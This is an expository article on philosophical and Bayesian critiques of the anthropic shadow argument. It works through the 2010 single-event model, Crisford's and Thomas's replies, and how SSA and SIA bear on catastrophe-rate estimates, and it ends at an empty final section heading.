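# Critiques of the anthropic shadow argument in catastrophic-risk estimation

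## The anthropic shadow argument and its 2010 model

The anthropic shadow is the set of past catastrophes that we could not have observed because they would have prevented our existence. According to the anthropic shadow argument, people who estimate a danger from its past frequency will put the rate too low, because the record they rely on leaves out these catastrophes. The argument mostly concerns natural dangers to all of humanity, such as asteroid impacts and the largest volcanic eruptions. Since 2022, several critics have replied that our survival is itself evidence of a low rate, and that once this evidence is counted, there is no bias left to correct.

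Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010), in *Anthropic Shadow*, gave the argument its best-known form. Milan Ćirković is an astronomer in Belgrade; Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom were then at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford. The core of their model comes from Ćirković (2007), *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem*, which applied it instead to a dispute over how unusual the Earth is among habitable planets.

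### Why a survivors' record looks suspect

An observation selection effect is a distortion that arises when the available data depend on there being someone to observe them. Bostrom (2002), in *Anthropic Bias*, a book-length study of such effects, begins with more ordinary cases of skewed sampling. An angler catches a hundred fish, all longer than six inches. The catch is good evidence that the pond holds few smaller fish if the net is fine, but no evidence if the net lets small fish through. Bostrom also quotes Francis Bacon's story of a man in a temple who was shown pictures of people who had made vows to the gods and escaped shipwreck. The man asked where he could see the pictures of those who had made vows and drowned.

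Our own existence can have the same effect as the net. Bostrom argues that we cannot infer from the evolution of intelligent life on Earth that it evolves on most planets like ours. However few such planets produce intelligent life, anyone asking the question lives on one that did or descends from its inhabitants. He adds a proviso that becomes important later in the debate. The reasoning holds only if intelligent life would have arisen somewhere under either hypothesis, whether it evolves on most such planets or only a few. If a hypothesis makes it unlikely that intelligent life would have arisen anywhere, our existence is evidence against that hypothesis.

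The anthropic shadow argument starts from the fact that only a surviving species can compile a record of past catastrophes. A geologist's count of giant eruptions over the last million years therefore cannot include one that killed everybody. Ćirković described this as a broken symmetry between past and future. A huge catastrophe may well happen in the future, but nobody should expect to find traces of one in the past, because nobody would have survived to find them.

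### Likelihood, and evidence about oneself

Ćirković and colleagues measured the distortion with Bayes's theorem, the standard rule for revising beliefs in light of evidence. The *prior* is the probability one gives a hypothesis before seeing the evidence. The *likelihood* is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. Multiplying the two for each hypothesis, then rescaling the products so that they add up to one, gives the *posterior*, the probability of each hypothesis given the evidence.

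Suppose a drawer holds two coins, a fair one and a bent one that lands heads nine times in ten. You take one without looking, so each has a prior of 1/2. You toss it once and get heads. The likelihood of heads is 0.5 for the fair coin and 0.9 for the bent one. Multiplying each likelihood by its prior gives 0.25 and 0.45, and dividing these by their sum, 0.70, gives posteriors of about 0.36 for the fair coin and 0.64 for the bent one. The odds now favour the bent coin by nine to five, because it was more likely to land heads.

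The probability that a hypothesis gives to the evidence "I exist, here and now" is much less obvious than the probability it gives to a coin toss, so philosophers have proposed special rules. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you reason as if chance had first picked a world according to its prior probability and then picked you at random from the observers in it. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), you do the same, but first multiply each world's prior probability by its number of observers.

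The *reference class* is the set of observers from which you treat yourself as a random draw. Bostrom found it hard to say whether it should include a gifted chimpanzee or a Neanderthal. In *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) mention several candidates, including all observers who could exist, all who exist at present, and only intelligent observers. They warn that the choice can change the answer substantially, although they believe that any sufficiently large class will do in their own framework. Ćirković and colleagues named neither SSA nor SIA in 2010, and they left it to their critics to ask whether either would support the paper's conclusion.

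### The single-event model

Take one very destructive event, for instance a volcanic eruption on the scale of Toba in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago. Let P be the catastrophe rate, here the chance that such an event happens within some given stretch of the past. Let Q be the survival chance, the probability that humanity comes through if it does happen. The evidence is that we exist today. If there was no catastrophe, the model makes our existence certain, so the likelihood of the evidence is 1. If there was a catastrophe, the likelihood is Q. Bayes's theorem then gives the probability that the catastrophe happened, given that we are here:

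Pr(catastrophe | we exist) = PQ / (1 − P + PQ)

The numerator is the chance that a catastrophe occurs and we survive it. The denominator is the total chance that we exist, with or without a past catastrophe. The result can never exceed P, and it is less than P whenever the event is neither impossible nor inevitable and carries some risk of killing everyone.

Ćirković and colleagues applied the formula with P = 0.5, an even chance of one Toba-scale eruption per million years, and Q = 0.1. The posterior is 0.05 / 0.55, or 1/11. Among a thousand Earths, five hundred would have no eruption. The other five hundred would have one, and the inhabitants would survive on fifty of those. Geologists would therefore find the eruption in the record on fifty of the 550 planets still inhabited, or one in eleven, even though it struck half of the original thousand.

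As a measure of the gap they defined an "overconfidence parameter", written η (eta), by dividing the prior probability of the catastrophe by its posterior probability:

η = P / Pr(catastrophe | we exist) = (1 − P + PQ) / Q

In the example, η is 0.55 / 0.1 = 5.5. Ćirković and colleagues took this to mean that the actual probability of such an eruption is 5.5 times "our initial estimate". Thomas (2024) disputes this reading in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*.

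If everyone is sure to survive a catastrophe, Q = 1 and η = 1, so there is no distortion. The distortion grows quickly as events become deadlier. With P still at 0.5, η is 50.5 when Q is 0.01 and 500.5 when Q is 0.001. As Q approaches zero, the numerator approaches 1 − P and the denominator approaches zero, so η rises without limit. η also rises as events become rarer, but less sharply. With Q fixed at 0.1, lowering P from 0.5 to 0.01 raises η from 5.5 to 9.91, close to its upper limit of 10 (1/Q), which it approaches as P approaches zero.

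At Q = 0 the event is always fatal, so no inhabited planet has one in its past, whether the true chance of disaster was one in a million or nine in ten. Ćirković and colleagues concluded that history carries no information about the rate of such events, and that "we should have no confidence in historically based probability estimates" for them. They used this to criticize a well-known argument that particle colliders are safe, which relies on the long survival of the Earth and the Moon.

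### From one event to a series

A geological record covers many periods, so the paper also sketches a model with N occasions for disaster, each with the same P and Q. (The original symbols are α for P and β for 1 − Q.) The probability that observers exist at the end and find exactly k catastrophes behind them is

Pr(k catastrophes, observers exist) = C(N, k) · Pᵏ · (1 − P)ᴺ⁻ᵏ · Qᵏ

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to place k catastrophes among N occasions. Adding this up over every possible k gives the chance that there are any observers left, which simplifies to (1 − P(1 − Q))ᴺ. With P = 0.5, Q = 0.1 and four occasions, that chance is about 9%. The inhabitants of the lucky planets would find on average 4/11 of a catastrophe in their past, where the true rate would lead one to expect two.

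Ćirković and colleagues then treated both quantities as unknown, with every pair of values equally probable beforehand. If the record contains no catastrophes, we learn nothing about how lethal they are. Each catastrophe in the record makes high lethality less credible, since we survived it. They said less about what their formula implies for P. The part of the formula containing P is the same as for k heads in N tosses of an ordinary coin, and critics base much of their case on this.

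### Craters, volcanoes and exploding stars

The paper's practical claim is that scientists routinely confuse the real distribution of chances in nature with the distribution of traces. For impacts, the real distribution is the population of asteroids and comets whose paths cross the Earth's, and the traces include craters and shocked glass. For supervolcanoes, it is the hot spots that feed them, and the traces include collapsed volcanoes and layers of ash. Forecasts require the real distribution, but the geological record contains only traces. Ćirković and colleagues held that, even after geologists have corrected for traces lost to erosion, a further correction is needed for events that would have left no humans to study them.

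They plotted events by time and severity. A sloping line, the "anthropic compatibility boundary", separates events that are compatible with our existence from those that are not. The region of incompatible events is the anthropic shadow. The line slopes because life recovers over time. The impact at Chicxulub in Mexico, about 65 million years ago, probably left the planet unfit for the evolution of intelligent observers two million years later, but it did not prevent us from evolving. An equally violent impact in the recent past might have done so.

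As a possible illustration, Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom plotted the known impact craters by size and age, using the 2010 Earth Impact Database. The plot shows almost no large, young craters, with Chicxulub the one clear exception. They pointed out that we could never find the trace of a body 100 km across that struck within the last million years, so the absence of such a trace doesn't show that these impacts have a negligible probability.

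The plot is still weak evidence for the anthropic shadow. Large bodies are rarer than small ones, and the recent past is a short interval. If giant impacts are very infrequent, we would therefore expect an empty corner even without a selection effect. The paper also states that the ages of many craters are poorly known.

Ćirković and colleagues did not apply the correction to every danger. They set three conditions: the hazard could have destroyed our species or its predecessors, its probability is sufficiently uncertain, and estimates of its frequency rest largely on records from the Earth. Four kinds of hazard met these broad criteria:

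- impacts of asteroids and comets
- supervolcanic eruptions
- supernovae and gamma-ray bursts, the most energetic of stellar explosions
- exceptionally strong solar flares

How well the argument applies to each hazard depends on what evidence exists beyond Earth's own record. Observations of other galaxies help to estimate the rate of stellar explosions, and they reduce the bias because no observer's survival depended on those explosions. The Moon offers a check on impact rates because erosion there is far slower, but precise dating of a large set of lunar craters was out of reach in 2010, and most of the big ones date from an exceptional bombardment about four billion years ago. The 2010 paper concedes in a footnote that telescope surveys of near-Earth objects now matter more than crater counts for estimating the impact hazard. Supervolcanoes perhaps fit the argument best, since no telescope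 can supply a substitute for the terrestrial record. They may also have come closest to ending humanity, as one speculative hypothesis holds that the Toba eruption reduced the population to about a thousand people.

### Three claims under one name

The argument is persuasive partly because readers easily confuse claims that differ greatly in certainty. It is indisputable that we have never experienced our own extinction and never could. Thomas, an Oxford philosopher and critic of the argument, begins by granting that if such a catastrophe had happened, we would not be here to find out.

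The observed frequency f is the share of past periods in which a planet's records show a catastrophe. Among planets that still have inhabitants after some long period, f is on average smaller than P. The example of the thousand Earths illustrates this, and the formula for the single event proves it. Crisford (2022), in *Against Anthropic Shadow*, a post on an online forum for effective altruists, calls this step "certainly true" but denies that the conclusion follows.

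He denies that we, with one such record, should raise our estimate of P above f. Ćirković and colleagues drew that conclusion without a separate argument. Their single-event model takes P as given and calculates how probable a past catastrophe is for people who survived. A risk analyst has the opposite problem of estimating P from a known f. Using Bayes's theorem for this requires a prior over the possible values of P and the likelihood, under each value, of all the evidence, including the fact that anyone is alive to collect it.

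## Why survival counts as evidence of a low rate

Crisford tested the argument by imagining a planet where catastrophes never kill everybody, but each one may permanently turn the sky from blue to green. Let P again be the chance of a catastrophe in any period, and let Q now be the chance that a catastrophe leaves the sky blue. After a long history, the inhabitants see that the sky is still blue.

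The inhabitants could now argue as Ćirković and colleagues did. Planets with blue skies have had fewer catastrophes, on average, than expected from their true rate (none, if every catastrophe turns the sky green). Since the inhabitants live under a blue sky, they should conclude that their records understate the danger, and raise their estimate. Crisford replied that this would be a mistake, because once the inhabitants have counted the catastrophes in their records, the colour of the sky gives them no further information about P.

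The proof is short. Suppose the records cover n periods and show k catastrophes. The likelihood of everything the inhabitants know has the same form as the 2010 formula for a series of dangers, except that Qᵏ is now the chance that all k catastrophes left the sky blue:

Pr(k catastrophes, blue sky | P) = C(n, k) · Pᵏ · (1 − P)ⁿ⁻ᵏ · Qᵏ

C(n, k) and Qᵏ do not depend on P, so they do not affect the relative likelihood of different values of P. The remaining part, Pᵏ(1 − P)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, is largest when P equals the observed frequency, f = k/n. The likelihood peaks more sharply there as the record gets longer.

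The 2010 formula therefore gives the same result for catastrophes that kill. With the paper's flat prior, ten catastrophes in 110 periods give an average estimate for P of 11/112, or about 0.098. This is slightly above the observed rate of 0.091, but ten heads in 110 coin tosses would give the same estimate for the probability of heads.

The result holds even if Q is unknown, as long as initial beliefs about P and Q are independent. Someone who expects the rarest catastrophes to be the deadliest has linked the two. After living through several, they have some reason to think that catastrophes of this kind are mild, and therefore common. Brewer and colleagues point out that such links between unknowns are normal in these problems and let data inform estimates of a quantity that does not appear in the likelihood. The inference is sound, but it has nothing to do with extinction, since people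 watching the sky could also make it.

### How the two effects cancel

If the shadow is an illusion, one would like to know why it looks so convincing. Thomas explains this in three steps, using supervolcanoes that sometimes end life on Earth:

1. The long survival of life is evidence that the eruption rate is low.
2. Given that life has survived, the observed frequency is evidence for a true rate well above it.
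3. These effects cancel, and the whole of the evidence supports a rate close to the observed frequency.

The algebra shows that the cancellation is exact. We can write the likelihood above as the probability that no eruption was fatal, multiplied by the probability of k eruptions given that none was:

(1 − P + PQ)ⁿ × C(n, k) · p₀ᵏ · (1 − p₀)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here p₀ = PQ / (1 − P + PQ) is the chance of an eruption in one period given that no fatal one occurred, the same expression as the posterior in the 2010 single-event model. Each of the n factors containing p₀ has the denominator 1 − P + PQ. Multiplying them by the survival term, (1 − P + PQ)ⁿ, cancels these denominators and leaves the original likelihood.

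Suppose geologists find ten eruptions in 110 periods, so that f = 1/11, and life has a one-in-ten chance of surviving each eruption (Q = 0.1). We can compare two hypotheses about the true rate, P = 1/11 and P = 1/2.

| Evidence | Probability if P = 1/11 | Probability if P = 1/2 | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fatal eruption in 110 periods | 8.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.8 × 10⁻²⁹ | 3.0 × 10²⁴ to 1 for 1/11 |
| Ten eruptions, given that none was fatal | 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.13 | 836,000 to 1 for 1/2 |
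| Ten eruptions, none of them fatal | 1.3 × 10⁻¹¹ | 3.6 × 10⁻³⁰ | 3.6 × 10¹⁸ to 1 for 1/11 |

Anyone who takes survival for granted will use only the middle row, which strongly favours the higher rate. The average surviving planet has had ten eruptions if P = 1/2, the number the geologists found, but only about one if P = 1/11. However, a planet has about a 1 in 12,000 chance of surviving all 110 periods if P = 1/11, and about a 1 in 3.6 × 10²⁸ chance if P = 1/2. This difference far outweighs the evidence from the eruption count, so the two pieces of evidence together strongly favour the lower rate.

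The order of the evidence does not affect the result. If the geologists first learned that there had been ten eruptions, they would estimate a rate near 1/11. If they then learned that none of the ten had been fatal, they would have no reason to change that estimate, because the number of fatal eruptions among ten depends only on Q.

Thomas calls stopping at the middle row a form of base-rate neglect. In the standard example, the odds that Jones is ill are 10,000 to 1, and Jones then gets a negative medical test result that favours health by 100 to 1. The result is strong evidence of health, but the odds are still 100 to 1 that Jones is ill.

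### What the figure 5.5 measures

Thomas finds it hard to tell what Ćirković and colleagues meant when they wrote that the actual probability in their example was 5.5 times "our initial estimate". If the initial estimate is the observed frequency, the claim is wrong.

The overconfidence parameter describes what someone who already knows the rate should expect to find. If P is 1/2 and no eruption has been fatal, eruptions should appear in about one period in eleven of the record, which is 5.5 times less often than they occur in general. A risk analyst starts instead with a record of eruptions in one period in eleven and wants to know P. Multiplying 1/11 by 5.5 gives 1/2, the hypothesis that did worse by a factor of 3.6 × 10¹⁸ in the table. Using the parameter as a correction is also impractical because its formula contains P, so the analyst would need to know P already to calculate it.

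Survivors who know P should expect f to be below P, but survivors who know f should not expect P to be above f. This is because survival is more probable if there were few eruptions. If survivors know the rate but not the number of eruptions, their survival therefore suggests that the number was small. Once they have counted the eruptions, their survival is no further evidence about the rate, because the rate has no further bearing on whether any of those eruptions were fatal.

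The same reasoning applies when every eruption is fatal (Q = 0), the case in which history is uninformative according to the 2010 paper. The record is bound to be empty, but the likelihood of surviving n periods is (1 − P)ⁿ, which falls steeply as P rises. Thomas compares this to a coin that lands tails a thousand times in a row, which should make us confident that its chance of heads is close to zero. The true chance of an eruption is probably somewhat higher than the observed frequency of zero, since it cannot be lower, but the same is true of the coin's chance of heads. In an online discussion of Thomas's paper, Trammell compared the case to a place where it has never rained, where it is sensible to start with some prior chance of rain and lower it as the dry spell lengthens.

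### Whether survivors may count their own survival

The sky and volcano cases still differ in one way, because the people under the blue sky could have looked up and seen green, but nobody could find a fatal eruption in their own planet's past. If this difference justified treating our existence as given, only the middle row of the table would matter, and the anthropic shadow would return. Nick Bostrom and the cosmologist Max Tegmark relied on a premise of this kind in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* (2005). They argued that the Earth's long survival cannot by itself show that cosmic disasters are rare, because observers can never find that their own species has failed to survive.

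Thomas replies that what we ought to believe depends on the evidence we have, and that it does not matter in itself whether we could have had different evidence. He imagines Jack, who belongs to the nth generation on an Earth with supervolcanoes, and Jill, who belongs to the nth generation on Mars, where there is no risk of extinction. Jill studies the Earth from a distance and learns how often its volcanoes have erupted and that no eruption was fatal. She would still be alive if the Earth had been sterilized, so she can clearly use its survival as evidence about the eruption rate.

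Jack and Jill can share almost everything they know. Both know how the eruptions work and how deadly they are, but not P. Both know the full history of the two planets, including that Jack and Jill exist and where each lives. Each also knows "I am either Jack or Jill". The only other thing Jack knows is that he is Jack. For this to change his estimate of P, it would have to be more probable under some values of P than under others. But whatever P is, the shared evidence leaves two possibilities, that he is Jack or that he is Jill, and Thomas argues that they are equally probable. He adds that even someone who assigned them unequal probabilities would not yet have found anything special about Jack's position.

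To be sure that no past eruption was fatal, Jack needs to know that he lives on Earth and that n generations have lived there. He had to learn both facts, and before he did, he might for all he knew have been Jill. This answers the objection that Jack, unlike Jill, can be sure without any investigation.

This is a strong argument against giving Jack and Jill different estimates, but it doesn't settle what Jill should think. Fatal eruptions reduce the number of people who ever live, in her world as in ours, and under some rules for reasoning about oneself, such as SSA, that can affect the probability one should assign to an eruption. Thomas holds that people in normal situations should match their beliefs to the known chances, and that it would be unfortunate if ordinary reasoning about coins required a theory of how many people exist. He expects this part of his argument to be controversial.

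### Fishing nets and centenarians

Jack's situation still resembles some textbook cases of biased data, such as Bostrom's angler with the coarse net. Thomas agrees that the angler learns nothing about small fish, but he separates her two pieces of evidence, which are that the net has six-inch holes and that she caught only large fish. Once she knows the size of the holes, she learns nothing more about small fish from the catch. She also learns nothing about them from the size of the holes, since we naturally assume that nobody chose the net with this pond in mind.

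Suppose instead that someone designed the net to catch every fish in the pond, and that the angler knows this. The large holes are now good evidence that there are no small fish. She could not have caught a small fish in either version, but she learns about the pond's fish only in this one. Jack's membership in the nth generation is evidence about P, like the large holes in this version, because a planet with a low rate is much more likely to have an nth generation.

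Survivorship bias, the mistake of treating those who survived something as typical of everyone who faced it, works the same way. Suppose David seeks out ten centenarians who eat a Mediterranean diet and finds that none of them has had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence for the diet, since he would have found some centenarians even if the diet were quite unhealthy. If he had instead picked ten young people on the diet at random and all ten had lived to a hundred, that would have been good evidence for it.

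Thomas does not claim that either version matches Jack's situation exactly. Whether survival is evidence of a low rate depends on whether anything guaranteed a survivor to look at, as David's search did. If there is only one Earth, nothing did. A universe with many inhabited planets is a harder case, because somebody would probably have survived even if the catastrophe rate were high.

### Moss's objection and the two guns

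Jonas Moss made the opposing case in the comments under Crisford's post. He distinguished a bird's-eye view, which takes in every possible history, from a worm's-eye view, which takes in only the histories that contain worms. He said that a fair version of the sky analogy would suppose that worms cannot live under a green sky. A worm must then take the blue sky as given and ask only how probable its records are under that sky. In the volcano example, this means using only the middle row of the table.

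Moss supported this with a thought experiment in which someone outside the universe draws one world after another, discards those with green skies, and shows you the first one with a blue sky. You should allow for the selection in that case, and Moss saw no relevant difference between it and our own. Crisford thought there was a large difference, at least if only one world exists. You were bound to see a blue sky because the sampler keeps drawing until one turns up, but nobody kept drawing Earths until one survived.

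They argued more directly over a game of Russian roulette with two guns, one of which fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You pick one at random, pull the trigger and survive. By Bayes's theorem, the odds are 999 to 1 that you are holding the safer gun. Moss at first held that you have learned nothing, because you could not have observed any other outcome.

Crisford answered by asking what you would do in a second round. If you learned nothing from surviving the first, you should not care whether you keep your gun or switch to the other, and a trivial bribe should make you switch. Someone who always keeps the same gun survives both rounds about half the time. Someone who always switches has to face the dangerous gun once, and survives both rounds about once in 1,000 times. Keeping your gun is still better if we count only people who survive the first round. About 998 in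 1,000 of those who keep their gun survive the second round, compared with two in 1,000 of those who switch.

Crisford also gave a version with planets. Suppose we live on one of two habitable planets and know that one suffers far more catastrophes than the other, but not which. If our planet's past had been quiet, we should want to stay, but a correction for the anthropic shadow might persuade us to move. These examples show that people who make decisions using probabilities that treat survival as certain will do badly. Crisford conceded that they don't prove that treating survival as certain is wrong as a theory of probability.

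Moss accepted the point. He wrote that his approach seemed incoherent to him because it treated survival as certain when learning about the guns but as uncertain when choosing between them. He concluded that the bird's-eye view, or perhaps something else, was better, though he was still uncomfortable pretending that we could have observed our own non-existence. He later added a note to his original comment saying that he no longer endorsed its arguments.

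A similar exchange took place in 2024, in the discussion of Thomas's paper. Will Howard described a game in which a player draws balls from a jar, replacing each one, and goes extinct if a ball is red. After many rounds, the survivors may either draw once more or accept a fixed 10% risk. Howard set the true chance of red at 20%, which makes the fixed risk the better choice. But all the survivors have seen only green balls, so they will judge the jar safe and draw again. He concluded that survivors should distrust their record and stay close to their prior. He changed his mind after simulating the game and finding that ordinary Bayesian updating gave survivors the best strategy.

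Howard's first argument fixed the jar in advance, but a player has to allow for different kinds of jar. Suppose half of all players get a jar with 20% red balls and the other half get a jar with 1%. After 30 rounds, about 600 players with the safer jar are still alive for every one with the dangerous jar, so nearly all the survivors who judge their jar safe are right. The few with the dangerous jar are badly misled, but only because of an improbable run of luck, which no method of inference can protect against. Brewer and colleagues likewise point out that a correct Bayesian calculation can still lead to a false conclusion when the data are unusual, and that the main reassurance is that such data are improbable.

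## Which anthropic theories, if any, produce the shadow

Jack and Jill should agree about the eruption rate, but they might both be using a rule, such as SSA, under which the number of observers matters. Jessica Taylor (2023) worked through an example under both SSA and SIA in *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*. She had expected SSA to support the anthropic shadow if there is only one inhabited world, but found that it does not.

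### Taylor's Cold War model

The model has one inhabited world, where the latent risk of nuclear extinction is either high or low and a cold war either happens or doesn't. All four combinations are equally likely beforehand. A cold war kills everybody with a probability of 99% if the risk is high and 10% if it is low. A billion people live before the time when a cold war might happen, and another billion live after it unless humanity has died out.

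According to the shadow argument, the fact that we are living after a cold war is no evidence about the risk, because nobody could have found themselves living after an extinction. The probability of high risk would therefore stay at 50%.

Under SSA, the probability of high risk before we look at the date is indeed 50%. Under SIA it is 43.6%, because worlds that end in extinction have half as many people and so get half the weight, and most of those are high-risk worlds. Our evidence then rules out every world without a cold war and every world that ended in one. Two possibilities remain:

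- high risk, cold war, survival: 1/4 × 1%
- low risk, cold war, survival: 1/4 × 90%

Both of these worlds contain two billion people, half of them born after the cold war. Under SSA, a randomly chosen person is therefore equally likely to be living after the war in either world, and SIA gives both worlds the same extra weight. Either way, the odds are 90 to 1 for low risk, so the probability of high risk falls to 1.1%.

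SSA and SIA agree here whatever numbers are chosen. As Taylor explains, they give different answers only if the worlds still possible after the evidence differ in population. She challenges anyone who still believes in the anthropic shadow to state a rule precisely enough that others can test it on other cases.

She also reports a separate objection from Michael Vassar, that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, who would rebuild. If our world were high-risk, most people in its history might well live after a first nuclear exchange, so we should expect to find traces of one in our past.

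### Two planets and the doomsday argument

The two rules can give different answers when there is more than one planet. In the online discussion of Thomas's paper, Lukas Finnveden imagined two planets, each with people in an early period and, if no catastrophe strikes, in a late period too. The chance of catastrophe is the same for both planets, either 50% or 10%, and the two values are equally likely beforehand. You are alive in the late period on one of the planets. How probable is it that the chance of catastrophe is 50%?

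Ordinary updating compares a survival chance of 0.5 with one of 0.9, so the probability that the risk is high is 0.5/1.4, or 0.357. SIA gives the same figure, but SSA gives 0.385 because of the other planet. If the risk is low, that planet has probably survived too, so there are more observers and you are a smaller share of them. Under SSA, this makes it less probable that you would be this person, which slightly weakens the evidence for low risk from your planet's survival.

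Trammell replied that this apparent small anthropic shadow is a remnant of the *doomsday argument*, which holds that humanity will probably die out sooner than we would otherwise think, because a long future would make us unusually early humans. Taylor illustrates the argument with two equally likely totals for all the humans who will ever live, a billion and a trillion. You learn that you are human number 45,639,104. Under SSA, the chance of being that person is one in a billion if the total is a billion and one in a trillion if it is a trillion, so the odds are 1,000 to 1 for the smaller total. Under SIA, the larger total starts with a 1,000 to 1 advantage because it contains more people. The two factors cancel, leaving the two totals equally likely.

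Trammell's point becomes clear if we ask what people on Finnveden's planets should believe in the early period, before they have survived anything. Under SIA, the probability of the higher risk is 0.50. Under SSA it is 0.57, because a larger share of all observers live early if the planets are dangerous. Reaching the late period then lowers the SSA figure to 0.385. Survival is therefore stronger evidence against high risk under SSA than under ordinary updating, since it divides the odds by 2.1 rather than 1.8. The final SSA figure is higher only because it started higher.

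The 2010 argument was that survivors should learn less from their record than they otherwise would from the same record, so Finnveden's example does not support it. He found the reply convincing and asked instead whether a narrower reference class might produce a real shadow.

### What a full shadow requires

It can, as *Against Anthropic Shadow* had already shown. The table extends Finnveden's example, keeping the risk the same on every planet.

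| Rule | Inhabited planets | Reference class | Probability of the higher risk, for people in the late period |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | any number | any containing them | 0.357 |
| SSA | one | everyone | 0.357 |
| SSA | two | everyone | 0.385 |
| SSA | very many | everyone | 0.413 |
| SSA | one | late period only | 0.357 |
| SSA | very many | late period only | 0.500 |

The last row is the only case in which survivors learn nothing from having survived. This requires both very many planets and a reference class that contains only observers at the same stage of history. With a single planet, the narrow class makes no difference, because a low risk makes it more likely that anyone reaches the late period.

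Crisford's formula explains the pattern. Let s be the chance that a planet's inhabitants survive one period, and suppose that all inhabited planets have the same constant population. Among very many planets, a share sⁿ still have inhabitants after n periods. Under SSA, the probability of finding yourself at that stage is

sⁿ / (the sum of sᵗ over every stage t in the reference class)

If the class contains only stage n, the sum is also sⁿ and the fraction is 1, whatever the risk. Survival then gives no information about the catastrophe rate, leaving only the misleading frequency in the record. If the class contains other stages, sⁿ remains in the numerator and exactly cancels the bias in the record. The sum in the denominator is larger when the risk is low, so dividing by it raises the estimate of risk, but this effect is the doomsday argument again.

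Crisford thinks the narrow reference class is arbitrary. It has to include aliens, and outside a toy model it is unclear which aliens are at "our" stage. They might be those living 4.5 billion years after their planet formed, 3.7 billion years after life began there, or 100,000 years after the first language. He also applies a test from Bostrom's *Anthropic Bias*, that a respectable anthropic argument should not depend much on the choice of reference class. Bostrom used the test against the doomsday argument, which requires a very inclusive class, and the shadow fails it because it requires a very exclusive one.

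Ćirković and colleagues did not defend such a class or mention reference classes. Trammell doubted that anyone had argued for a principle that would produce the shadow, and guessed that most people would find the principle's implications stranger than those of SSA or SIA.

### How large the class should be

Brewer and colleagues give a more general reason to distrust narrow reference classes. In their framework, Full Indexical Conditioning, the likelihood of your evidence is the probability that someone with exactly your memories exists, multiplied by the probability of picking that person at random from the reference class.

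Suppose Alice has grown up in a prison cell, knows that she was born in Wales, and wonders how large Wales is compared with the United States. If her reference class is the people of the two countries, the likelihood of her being born in Wales is the Welsh share of their combined population. If she enlarges the class to the United Kingdom and North America, that likelihood is multiplied by the two countries' share of the larger population, but the factor that answers her question stays the same. Brewer and colleagues conclude that the choice of class makes no substantive difference as long as the class is large enough for the question. A class that is too small gives wrong answers. To estimate what proportion of British people are Welsh, for instance, Alice needs a class at least as large as the United Kingdom.

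By this standard, a class limited to our own stage of history seems too small for estimating a catastrophe rate, because the rate affects how many people live at late stages compared with early ones, and the class leaves out the early ones. The drawback of enlarging it is that the framework then implies a mild form of the doomsday argument, in which the likelihood of a total human population N is proportional to 1/N, provided that N is at least as large as one's birth rank.

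These objections are much weaker for catastrophes that struck before there were any observers. Crisford's planets have observers from the start, but the Earth had none for most of its history, and a planet sterilized during that time never has any. Even the broadest reference class then contains only observers whose planets survived. If there are very many planets with the same catastrophe rate, SSA produces a full shadow for these early catastrophes without any special choice of reference class. Full Indexical Conditioning gives a similar result. When Brewer and colleagues apply it to the origin of life on a large number of planets, Alice can infer little more from her existence than that observers were likely to arise somewhere.

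The shadow in this case still depends on the rate being the same everywhere. Finnveden noted that SSA and SIA agree again if some planets are dangerous and others safe, because most survivors then live on safe planets and should expect to be on one. Rates of volcanic eruption presumably vary with a planet's geology. A common rate is more plausible for a disaster that depends only on the laws of physics, such as vacuum decay, which would destroy everything in its path. SIA produces no shadow in either case, because a low rate means more observers, and SIA gives more weight to hypotheses with more observers, which restores the evidence from survival.

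### Matching belief to known chances

Thomas relies on his principle that beliefs should normally match the known chances, rather than choosing between these rules. The difficulty arises when a coin toss affects how many people exist.

Suppose a coin toss leads to a world of ten people if it lands heads and a hundred if it lands tails, and Jacob exists in both. He has forgotten who he is. Learning that he is Jacob favours the smaller world by ten to one, because he had a one-in-ten chance of being Jacob there and a one-in-a-hundred chance in the larger one. His confidence in heads therefore can't match the coin's chance both before and after he learns his name. SSA makes it match before, which leads to the doomsday argument. Thomas argues that it should match after he learns his name, because people who know who they are need a rule for reasoning about chances far more than people who don't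 know who they are.

Thomas (2021), in *Doomsday and objective chance*, develops this into a version of the Principal Principle, the philosopher David Lewis's rule that belief should usually follow known chance, and uses it to answer the doomsday argument. Thomas's version also removes the shadow, even with many planets, because the chance of a record given P is the ordinary coin-tossing chance. Someone committed to SSA will object that Thomas has assumed what they deny, but they would then have to accept that the probability they give to an ordinary coin toss can depend on how many people will be born as a result.

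### A planner's advice to a later self

Christopher King argued against the shadow in 2023 without relying on any of these rules. He claimed that the shadow is *reflectively inconsistent*, meaning that people who use it would, by their own standards, decide to stop. Before a possible catastrophe, a person choosing a policy for their later self to follow would want the one with the highest expected utility, which is the average value of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities.

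King then imagined "anthropic undeath", a fictional state in which, whenever you would have died, you continue as an agent whose only option is to do nothing. Every outcome keeps its original value, including whatever you lose by dying. Since this agent has the same effect on the world as a dead person, each policy has the same expected utility in the fiction as in reality. In the fiction you never stop existing, so there is no selection effect to correct for, and the best policy uses ordinary updating. The same policy must therefore be best in reality.

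He illustrated this with a coin marked "zero" on one side and "one" on the other, which kills you if it lands on one. The coin is equally likely to be fair or to always land on zero. Before each toss, you state a probability p that it will land on one. A friend then receives 1000 × (1 − (p − x)²) units of something valuable, where x is the result. Your friend's expected reward is highest if you state the probability you actually believe. Your friend receives the reward even if you die.

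Suppose seven tosses have all come up zero. According to the shadow argument, you have learned nothing, so the coin still has an even chance of being fair and your forecast should be 25%. Before the game, however, you would have put the chance that the coin is harmless and you reach this point at 1/2, and the chance that it is fair and you reach this point at 1/256. The odds are therefore 128 to 1 that the coin is harmless, so the chance of a fair coin is 1/129 and the best forecast is half of that, 1/258. A policy of answering 25% at this point would lose your friend about 30 units on average, as calculated before the game.

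Unlike Crisford's bribe to switch guns, this applies to stated probabilities as well as to choices between actions. But it assumes that you care about the outcomes where you die. Someone who cared only about payments received while alive would answer zero, which is even further from 25%, because the forecast would matter to them only if the coin landed on zero.

### Lucky escapes and colliders

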